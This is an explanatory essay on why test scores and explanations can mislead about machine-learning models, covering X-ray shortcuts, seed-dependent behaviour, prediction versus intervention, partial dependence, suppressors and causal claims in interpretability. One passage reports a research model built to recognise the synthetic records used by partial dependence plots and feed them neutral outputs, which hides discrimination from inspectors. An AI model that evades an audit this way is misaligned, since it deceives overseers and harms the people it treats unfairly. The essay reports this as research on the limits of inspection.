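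A model can score higher on the pooled test than on either hospital alone because AUC compares pairs of patients, and pooling adds pairs with one patient from each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. At those rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these right. It also gets half of the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital right by chance, and it gets the remaining 2% wrong, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the lungs, and it scored 0.861.

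The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. Metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image helped it, but most other regions also revealed the hospital. The pneumonia network therefore had this information available, but may not have used it. To test whether such networks do use it, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They tested the networks on held-out images from both hospitals and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

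| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Anyone who chose among these five networks by held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the held-out score clearly rose as the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia.

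Training and testing at one hospital would not have removed the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

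### Models that tie on the test

In the two-hospital data, the shortcut raised the score, so any good optimiser would tend to find it. A different problem arises when the intended relation and a shortcut score equally well, as shape and position did in the star-and-moon images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models with equally strong held-out scores. Earlier researchers had studied such sets of models under other names, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that in many practical systems the models in a set can behave very differently in use.

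D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early counts, but the ten-day infection peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the two-day infection with about 4.5%. They found that the values their fitting procedure returned depended on where it started. More early case counts wouldn't have shown which values were right, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious could.

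The researchers then retrained several neural networks many times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images. Similarly, the performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test.

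Copies of a model can also differ in which shortcuts they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate. They then tested the versions on sentences in which the wording settled the answer, and measured how much each version's confidence that the pronoun referred to the person with a given profession changed with the pronoun's gender. The correlation between these changes and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions.

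Retraining with several seeds helps to locate the source of a defect. If every copy has the defect, the data or the objective probably favours it. If only some copies have it, the data and objective do not determine whether a model learns it, and engineers may be able to add a requirement that rules out the defective copies without lowering the test score.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in speech recognition. The study adapted a two-billion-parameter speech model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. On held-out audiobooks, the six copies' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the best audiobook score did worst. The error rate for Black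 speakers, the highest of any group, spanned 4.68 points across the copies. A researcher with only one copy would have reported a margin of error covering 1.76 points, because the usual calculation accounts only for the choice of test recordings.

Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced these differences but did not remove them, and making three passes through the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce them. Ginjala and colleagues warn that estimates from six copies are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also varied how much the model compresses the audio, and this affected the gaps between age groups and between men and women more than the seed did.

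These differences between copies also affect comparisons of designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence than they usually demand before claiming that one model outperforms another. The differences also limit what an inspection or a test can establish, because a result for one copy may not hold after the developer retrains the model.

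### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Even a model that predicts accurately for every kind of person can be a bad guide to a decision. Let X be what the records say about a person, A the action someone took, such as assigning a tutor, and Y the outcome. Training on past records estimates the average outcome under the decisions people made at the time:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(A = a | X) · E[Y | X, A = a]

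The terms P(A = a | X) describe the old policy. Someone choosing a new policy needs E[Y | X, do(A = a)], where do(A = a) means setting the action to a for everyone with features X, regardless of who would have received it under the old policy.

In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 200 have a reading difficulty, and each of them has a tutor. Of these 200, 6% drop out, but 30% would without tutoring. The other 800 have no tutors, and 10% of them drop out, which tutoring would reduce to 6%. A model trained on the school's records correctly predicts a dropout risk of 6% for pupils with a reading difficulty and 10% for the rest. The school wants to tutor the pupils at highest risk, so it moves all 200 tutors to the larger group.

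| Pupils | Dropouts before | Dropouts after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a reading difficulty | 12 (tutored) | 60 (no tutors) |
| 200 others who receive the tutors | 20 (no tutors) | 12 (tutored) |
| 600 others | 60 (no tutors) | 60 (no tutors) |
| Total | 92 | 132 |

The school could not have foreseen this from a held-out test on the old records. Every pupil with a reading difficulty in those records had a tutor, so the records don't contain the 30% figure. If the tutors had made no difference to these pupils, the records would look the same, but moving the tutors would have prevented eight dropouts.

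*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a more general version. Suppose Y = X + N·A + noise, where higher Y is better, A is the dose of a treatment relative to some standard, and N is the effect of each extra unit. The best prediction from X alone is X + 1 if past doses averaged 1 and N is 1, but also if past doses averaged −1 and N is −1, so the same perfectly calibrated model fits both a helpful treatment and a harmful one. A decision maker who is wrong about past doses can infer the wrong sign for N from a correct prediction. In the paper's example, telling them the true average dose fixes the mistake.

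Engineers can sometimes estimate the missing quantity from records. If the records state what action each person received, and people with the same X received different actions, engineers can estimate E[Y | X, A = a] for each action. This equals E[Y | X, do(A = a)] if nothing outside the records influenced both the action and the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this condition may fail if, for instance, decision-makers relied on impressions they didn't record. Causal graphs, diagrams of what influences what, help designers judge whether the condition is plausible.

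Child protection agencies face this problem when they decide which children to screen in for further action. Their records include both children they screened in and children they screened out. According to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model trained on the recorded outcomes can misjudge the risk a child would face without intervention, and so misdirect the screening. The paper examines whether code written by large language models accounts for this, which matters if agencies use such code to build their risk models.

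Risk without intervention is still different from the benefit of intervening. In the school, tutoring lowers the dropout rate by 24 points for pupils with a reading difficulty and by 4 points for the others, so the pupils at greatest risk without tutoring also gain the most from it. But suppose tutoring lowered the rate for pupils with a reading difficulty only from 30% to 29%. They would still be at the highest risk, but 200 tutors would prevent just two dropouts among them, compared with eight among the other pupils. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) distinguishes targeting people by baseline risk from targeting them by how much the intervention would improve their outcome.

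The same paper argues that prediction alone is enough when decision makers already know how their actions change outcomes. For example, a council deciding whether to grit its roads needs only a good frost forecast, because gritting does not affect the weather and the council knows what grit does to ice.

### How conditions change after release

A deployment shift may just be a change in population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure, each using different but closely correlated genetic variants. The versions performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. Engineers can test for such failures before release if they can get labelled data from the new population.

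People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Lipton uses credit ratings as an example. Someone who owes $3,000 on a $6,000 credit limit is using 50% of it. If the bank doubles the limit and the person's spending stays the same, that share falls to 25% and the rating may improve, though the person is no better able to repay. Old records can't show how often people will raise their scores this way once they learn what the formula rewards. Anyone who reads the formula can see which inputs applicants can easily change, and that includes the applicants if it is published.

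Some shifts come from decisions people make using the model, as in the school. Nobody can collect data on these shifts until someone acts on the predictions. In the school, monitoring would at least have revealed the error, because 30% of the pupils with a predicted risk of 6% would have dropped out. But monitoring can also make a harmful policy look like a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses cases in which doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome.

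Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with a good outlook, of whom 80 survive, and 100 with a poor outlook, of whom 50 survive. A model correctly ranks the two groups, and the hospital stops treating patients with a poor outlook, of whom only 20 in 100 now survive. Deaths rise from 70 to 100 per 200 patients, but the model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.80 because the groups' outcomes are further apart. A manager watching the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. The paper proves that such cases can arise even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, and its numerical experiments produce them without extreme treatment effects. It also points out that a useful model may become less accurate over time, because a warning turns out to be wrong when doctors respond to it by saving the patient.

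### The case for better testing

All of these failures got past a particular kind of test, and one response is to use better tests rather than look inside the model. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. There may be other ways to achieve those ends, so treating interpretability as the goal narrows the search for solutions. An account of a model's internal causes may not even justify its decision. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper compares such an account to a person's describing which of their neurons are firing when asked for their reasons. The summary also quotes Krishnan's concession that the paper does not make "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

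*EIS II*, a post in a series on interpretability for engineers, illustrates Krishnan's point with an invented story based on a real case in which Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the story, one researcher studies the network's neurons at length and proposes a repair that introduces new errors. Another looks at the training data, sees that it contains very few Black people, adds more and retrains the model, which mostly fixes the problem. An invented story isn't evidence about which approach usually works, but checking the data first takes little effort.

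The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, recounts his observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. In his view, what matters to patients is that a treatment works. Less accurate models can harm them, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless its benefits outweigh the risk. He answers the asthma case by saying that the pneumonia model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. On this view, hospitals should use a system only for tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, and should compare it with current practice in prospective trials, which follow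 new patients from when the system comes into use.

Testers can use more than a random split. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: comparing a model's performance across subgroups, measuring it on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, and changing the model's inputs to see how its outputs respond. Testing at several outside hospitals can expose shortcuts that depend on local equipment. Zech and colleagues call for both outside testing and prospective tests in real use.

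Randomised trials are the strongest tool because they directly measure the effect of using the model. Suppose twenty schools like the invented one join a trial, and ten, chosen at random, assign tutors according to the model. The expected number of dropouts would be 1,320 in those ten schools and 920 in the other ten. The organisers could see that the policy does harm without inspecting the model or knowing anything about reading difficulties. A trial can therefore detect a failure that nobody thought of, as long as the failure affects the measured outcome and happens often enough during the trial.

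### What tests can miss

Stress tests cover only the failures someone has thought of. To test for the chest-drain shortcut, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues started from an earlier team's finding and had two students label X-rays by hand until they had 300 cases of collapsed lung with drains. External data may contain the same shortcut as the training data, and they cite a study of COVID-19 X-rays that concluded external testing was not enough to establish reliability.

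Trials don't depend on imagination in this way, but the results take time, and some people are harmed in the meantime. In the twenty-school trial, the evidence against the model is 400 extra dropouts. Trials are also poor at finding rare failures. If a failure never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A trial of 3,000 patients with no failures is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million patients a year would have 1,000 failures a year.

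The comparison with aspirin also has limits, because aspirin's chemical composition stays the same while developers often retrain their models. D'Amour's and Ginjala's results suggest that a retrained model may behave differently even if its test score hasn't changed. Repeating the trial for every version would be slow and expensive.

Hatherley and colleagues object that London infers too quickly that an accurate system will benefit patients. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly, and doctors may ignore a system they can't understand or misread its output. A less accurate system that they understand could therefore lead to better results. This is a good reason not to choose systems by accuracy alone, but it isn't an objection to trials, which measure how patients fare when doctors use the system. London asks for such trials too.

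The remaining disagreement is about what understanding a model adds to testing it. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a medical model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure the model works in new settings, or for doctors to make good decisions with it. That seems about right. If a harm is common, appears quickly and affects an outcome people already measure, a randomised trial can settle whether to use the model, and explaining how the model works adds little. Inspecting the model is more useful before a trial, when it can suggest what to test and prevent some of the harm, and for failures too rare or too slow for a trial to catch.

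In the invented school, a teacher who read the model would have seen that a reading difficulty lowered a pupil's predicted risk, and might have asked why before anyone moved a tutor. But the teacher could not have learned from the model that 30% of those pupils would drop out without help. To find that out, the school would have needed information from outside its records, such as results from schools that don't provide tutors.

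## Deciding which relations the model should use, and what its workings say about causes

The teacher in the invented school would have questioned the reading-difficulty term only because teachers expect such a difficulty to raise the risk of dropping out. Without an expectation like that, an inspector can explain almost any relation, and an inspection that would have accepted the opposite relation too hasn't tested anything. For example, if a heart model gives tall patients a lower risk, a doctor can attribute it to good nutrition in childhood, and if it gives them a higher risk, to the strain a bigger body puts on the heart.

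Guidance for American insurance regulators can lead to this problem. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) describes how, under this guidance, insurers that set rates with tree-based models are expected to plot how each input relates to the predicted quantity and give a rational explanation for what they observe. The insurer writes that explanation after seeing the plot. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may also adapt their own judgement to an incorrect explanation, which reinforces the mistake.

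Designers can guard against both by writing down which relations they expect, and in which direction, before anyone inspects the model. A relation they didn't expect may still be a discovery, but if they accept it as one, they have to record that they changed their minds and what evidence persuaded them.

### Drawing the graph

A causal graph is a convenient way to write down the expectations. An arrow from A to B means changing A would change B. The graph must include the outcome, the model's inputs, and any unrecorded factor that affects two or more of them.

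Suppose a hospital wants a model that estimates from routine records whether a patient has a certain disease. The disease raises blood pressure. Age also raises blood pressure but has no connection with the disease, a situation that Haufe and colleagues use as an example. The doctors draw three lines:

- disease → blood pressure ← age
- disease → doctor's suspicion → scan ordered
- disease → specialist ward → laboratory code

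They can then label each relation as wanted, tolerable or forbidden. The model should use wanted relations, so failing to use one is a fault. It may use tolerable relations but must not use forbidden ones.

| Input | Expected relation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Higher pressure raises the estimate | Wanted |
| Age | At equal blood pressure, greater age lowers the estimate | Tolerable, as a correction to blood pressure |
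| Scan ordered | An order raises the estimate | Tolerable in a second opinion, forbidden if the model decides who gets a scan |
| Laboratory code | None | Forbidden |

The laboratory code predicts the disease only because this hospital sends the specialist ward's samples to one laboratory, and another hospital will have other arrangements. Whether the model should use scan orders depends on how the hospital uses the model. If doctors use it to decide whether to order a scan, a model that needs the scan order as an input is useless. The entry for age includes the condition "at equal blood pressure" because the expected direction of a relation often depends on the model's other inputs.

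### Forecasting and acting

None of the inputs in the table causes the disease, yet a model that uses blood pressure can estimate perfectly well who has it. Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a simpler case in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose that hours of study determine a student's grade, apart from some random noise:

Grade = α + β · Hours + noise

A teacher can reverse the regression and estimate from the grades how long each student studied. But adding a few points to a student's grade doesn't change the hours that student has studied, so the teacher can't use the reversed equation to work out how to change them.

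A non-causal predictor is therefore acceptable for pure forecasting, as long as whatever produces the association stays in place, but not for choosing actions. A drug that lowers blood pressure would lower the hospital model's estimate without affecting the disease. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about software that tells rejected loan applicants what to change, since the change may improve only the model's output. Choosing an action requires evidence that the action affects the outcome.

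### The model's output and the world's outcome

In a 2024 talk, Zhao distinguished "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". An inspector may want to know which inputs cause the model's output, or which factors cause the outcome the model predicts. People often confuse these questions because the same variable names appear in both.

An intervention test, such as editing only the blood pressure in a patient's record, shows how that edit affects the model's output. Hidden common causes can't distort the result, because the inspector set the value and the model computes its output only from the record. The test can't show what causes the disease, because editing the record doesn't change the patient's body.

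Zhao and Hastie report that "importance" has three meanings. An input may be important because it strongly affects the model's output, because the model predicts worse without it, or because changing it would change the outcome. Blood pressure in the hospital model is important in the first two ways but not the third.

In Lipton's flu vaccination example, the sign of the weight on vaccination depends on the model's other inputs, as these invented figures for 2,000 people illustrate.

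| Group | Vaccinated | Flu among them | Unvaccinated | Flu among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frail people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 1,000 others | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk for both frail people and others. But a linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points, because frail people are at higher risk and get vaccinated more often. If the engineers add an input for frailty, the weight becomes −6 points. Each weight correctly describes how its model computes its output. An inspector who had written only "vaccination should lower the risk" would reject the first model for discouraging vaccination and miss that it lacks an input for frailty.

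### Partial dependence and the back-door condition

For models without readable weights, a common tool is the partial dependence plot. Split the inputs into those of interest, X_S, and all the others, X_C. The plot shows the average output when X_S takes a chosen value and the other inputs keep their usual distribution:

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C)

In practice, an analyst sets X_S to x_S in every record, runs the model, and averages the predictions. If the model has learned the flu table exactly, setting everyone to "vaccinated" gives (10% + 2%)/2 = 6%, and setting everyone to "unvaccinated" gives (20% + 4%)/2 = 12%.

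Zhao and Hastie noticed that this formula matches one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from records:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C)

If the model f predicts the average outcome accurately, its partial dependence plot estimates the effect of X_S on the outcome in the world, provided X_C satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion has two parts:

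1. No variable in X_C is an effect of X_S, direct or indirect.
2. X_C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X_S and the outcome that has an arrow pointing into X_S.

In the flu example, the back-door path is vaccination ← frailty → flu. Including frailty in the model blocks this path, so if frailty is the only common cause, the drop from 12% to 6% is the effect of vaccination. Suppose the engineers also add each person's antibody level after vaccination. This violates the first part of the back-door criterion, because antibodies are an effect of the vaccine. The plot now holds antibodies fixed while it varies vaccination, so if the vaccine works only through antibodies, the curve will be flat.

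Adding inputs can also open a path. For example, health-conscious people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to visit a clinic in December, while people with weak lungs may be more likely both to visit and to catch flu. The path is vaccination ← health-consciousness → visit ← weak lungs → flu. It creates no bias while the model leaves out visits, because two arrows meet at the visit. Once the model includes visits, it compares visitors with other visitors, and those who aren't health-conscious probably came because of their lungs. Vaccinated visitors then look healthier than unvaccinated ones for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

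Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. Plots from three kinds of model suggested that pollution made little difference to prices until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. To interpret this pattern as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution doesn't influence the other inputs, such as crime and house size, and that those inputs block every back-door path. They describe these assumptions as subjective judgement and leave open whether the drop is causal. The models could not have settled the question, because the assumptions are about Boston itself rather than the models.

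Partial dependence can mislead about the model's output too, for two reasons that Xin and colleagues describe. First, a flat curve may mean that an input has no influence, or that it raises the output for some people and lowers it for others. Plotting a separate curve for each person shows which is the case. Second, the method creates unrealistic records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. Xin and colleagues built a model that detects such records and returns whatever values will make the plot look neutral, while its outputs for almost all real people stay the same. On car insurance and criminal justice data, this hid a model's discriminatory behaviour from the plot. An inspector who doesn't trust the supplier should therefore run intervention tests on records that could belong to real people.

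### When inputs affect one another

Editing one input while holding the rest fixed may not show what happens when a person's circumstances change, because several inputs may change together. Zhao gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model that outputs x₂. Editing x₁ in a record never changes the output. But if x₂ is the product of x₁ and a hidden coin toss (also 1 or −1), changing x₁ in the world flips x₂ and therefore the output. The records don't reveal this dependence, because all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ would be equally common with or without it.

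Causal dependence plots, introduced by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), deal with this by adding a causal model of the inputs. The analyst states how the inputs affect one another, changes one of them, lets the others respond and feeds the results to the model under inspection. The total dependence plot shows the output when the other inputs respond. The natural direct dependence plot holds them at their recorded values, and Loftus and colleagues prove that it equals a partial dependence plot.

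In their main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Leaving out the noise, and in arbitrary units, the equations are

F = 2P³ and S = F − P²

If parental income P rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, salary falls by 0.75. But the extra income also raises funding by 1.75, so salary rises by 1 overall. Someone who saw only the direct plot would conclude that richer parents lower a graduate's pay. Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on data from these equations. The forest's direct dependence on income rose where the true direct effect fell, so even the right kind of plot, though accurate about the forest, was wrong about income's direct effect on graduates' salaries.

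These plots are only as good as the causal model behind them, and Xin and colleagues note that finding the right model can be hard in practice. Designers who have already drawn a graph for their expectations can use it as a first version, but they still need to estimate how strong each arrow is.

### Suppressor variables

Even a model with two weights, both in plain view, can lead a careful reader astray. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work through a case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The target z is 1 or −1. The first input mixes it with noise n, and the second input records only the noise:

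x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

A linear model with weights (1, −1) predicts z perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = (z + n) − n = z. For example, if z = −1 and n = 1.5, then x₁ = 0.5, which has the wrong sign, but subtracting x₂ gives −1. The two weights are equally large, even though x₂ alone predicts z no better than a coin toss. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative input. In a more general version of the example, the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the best weight on x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁. If c = 0.9 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the weight on x₂, which looks useless, is 2.7 times the size of the weight on x₁, which is informative.

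Many post hoc methods also credit the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues derive this for gradients, partial dependence and permutation importance, which shuffles an input and measures how much accuracy falls. Haufe and colleagues list several more, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. They argue that simple models have the same limitation, because nobody can interpret a weight unambiguously without knowing how the training data were generated.

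Whether these methods are wrong depends on the question. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the model's output, so a large score for x₂ describes the model correctly. It would be wrong to take that score as evidence that x₂ carries information about z. If the noise itself changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. In Loftus and colleagues' terms, the direct dependence on x₂ is strong and the total dependence on the noise is zero.

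The hospital's entry for age is a suppressor of this kind. A blood pressure of 150 is more suspicious in a 30-year-old than in a 75-year-old, so a good model subtracts something for age. If the doctors had written "age has nothing to do with this disease, so its weight must be zero", they would have rejected the better model.

The stakes are higher with protected attributes. Suppose a hiring test scores one group five points too low, for reasons unrelated to the job. A model that ignores group membership will underrate that group's members, and adding five points to their scores would treat equally able applicants equally. Haufe and colleagues point out that you can't tell such a correction from discrimination by looking only at the model's weight on a protected attribute. If the law forbids the correction anyway, the relation belongs in the forbidden column for that reason, and the designers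 should look for a better test.

One remedy for linear models, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor gets no credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by applying it to a simple approximation of the model around each case. On artificial images whose informative pixels were known in advance, this method gave less credit to irrelevant pixels than the alternatives did. The method requires representative training data, which an inspector who can only query the model may not have.

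### Answers without questions, or hypotheses to test

Haufe and colleagues use suppressors to argue more broadly that most explanation methods began as algorithms, with no statement of the problem they were meant to solve. If a method's inventors never define a correct explanation, the method's output becomes the definition of importance, and no one can show that it is wrong. Haufe and colleagues want developers to ask what regulators, doctors or engineers need to know, turn each need into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. For example, a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects hiring and an engineer who wants to delete unused inputs need different methods.

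Other researchers ask only that an explanation be worth testing, not that it be correct. Lipton reported the hope that interpreting a model could suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) takes this approach to medical images, and argues that researchers rarely test or criticise explanations. It proposes experiments in an image viewer that slide a window across the picture to test parts of an explanation, and a vision-language model that scores rival explanations by how well they predict. It acknowledges that the scoring may not yet be precise enough to pick the best of several good candidates.

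Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further than either side in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with dozens of authors, including Haufe. They propose that experts verify a system's predictions instead of asking for post hoc explanations of them. They still see a role for technical analysis of models, as long as nobody presents it as an account of the world.

The first two positions are closer than they sound, because a hypothesis that an experiment could refute already contains the kind of defined question Haufe and colleagues ask for. The practical difference is how many false leads an inspector can tolerate. A method that sometimes flags suppressors is still useful if an inspector with query access can check a suspicious input in a minute. But a list of "important" inputs may do more harm than good when checking requires a clinical trial or nobody intends to check.

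### Evidence about a model's internals

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a neural network's internal components as well as its inputs. They can delete a component (ablation) or copy its activity from one run into another (patching). Several papers from 2026 argue that people often claim more from such experiments than the evidence supports.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

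| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in a layer predicts refusal | Someone can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusals on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new attacks |
| For one prompt that got past the model, a certain change would have caused refusal | A claim about that one run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

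In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They scored claims by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so loose wording may explain part of the gap. They attribute the gap to the field's immature terminology, not to unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu (2026) make a related complaint in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Concluding that a component is the mechanism because patching it changes the output requires further assumptions, such as that the patch didn't activate a separate, dormant pathway. They cite work in which patching the expected direction in a model's activity changed its behaviour as predicted, but activating an orthogonal direction did too. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions,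 and eight wholly or partly offered a good validation score instead. They chose the ten by hand, and a follow-up on 30 papers relied on titles and abstracts, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field.

They propose that a paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed.

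*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes whether a variable is present, attributed, perturbable and causally used in a model. None of these properties implies the next. For example, Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from almost any part of an X-ray, but needed further experiments to learn whether pneumonia networks used that information. *What Would Falsify It?* calls for controls specific to the variable being tested. Damaging a component may change an answer only because the model needs that component to write fluent text, so the researcher should also show that a comparable change unrelated to the variable doesn't have the same effect.

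Papers also differ over what shows that a component is necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to remove the component and see whether the behaviour disappears, then supply only that component's activity and see whether the behaviour returns. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions but regard necessity as a counterfactual claim, which must state what else stays fixed. Redundancy is one reason for caution, because if either of two components can produce a refusal, the model will still refuse after one is removed, even if that component had been producing the refusal.

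Joshi and colleagues cite Nanda for the pragmatic view that methods should be judged by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence has ruled out other internal explanations, and they point to probes that failed when the data changed. The pragmatic standard seems adequate for a tool that people can keep testing in the conditions where they use it. Checking that a model doesn't use a forbidden relation is more demanding, because the designers want to know that the model won't rely on the laboratory code in a hospital where nobody has tried it yet.

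### Robust agents and causal models

Perhaps a model that performs well under enough new conditions must have learned the right causes, whether or not an inspector can find them in it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind for an agent that sees part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. They show that if regret is low under a large enough set of changes to the environment, the agent's policy contains an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility.

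A simplified example illustrates the proof. An agent guesses whether a patient has a fever and earns one point for a correct guess. We tell it that an outbreak has infected everyone, and that a randomly chosen share q of patients then took a drug that removes any fever. If infection causes fever with probability p, the share with a fever is (1 − q)p. An optimal agent switches its guess from "fever" to "no fever" when that share falls to one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

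We then tell the agent that a cure has cleared every infection, and that a share q of patients took a drug that always causes fever. If the agent switches to "fever" at q = 4/9, the fever rate without infection must be 0.1. We have now learned from the agent's guesses alone that infection raises the rate of fever from 10% to 80%. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch slightly early or late, which would put the first estimate between 0.784 and 0.816 instead of at 0.8. Richens and Everitt show that for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find low-regret policies under such changes.

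The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent copes with every mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables, and it copes with them for all the variables in the environment.
- Some change to the environment alters the best decision. Otherwise one fixed policy would do.
- The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This covers classification and forecasting.
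- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the outcome and never its average.

The third assumption excludes the school's choice of whom to tutor, because tutoring changes who drops out. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

The theorem is most useful for checking a model when read in reverse. If a classifier has not learned the causal structure, some change to the environment will make it do badly, however well it scores on data like its training data. The theorem doesn't identify that change or show whether it will ever happen. It also implies a limit on what training can achieve. Records of a disease and a symptom can't show which causes the other without added assumptions or data from changed conditions, so training on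 those records alone can't guarantee a model that adapts to every change in either.

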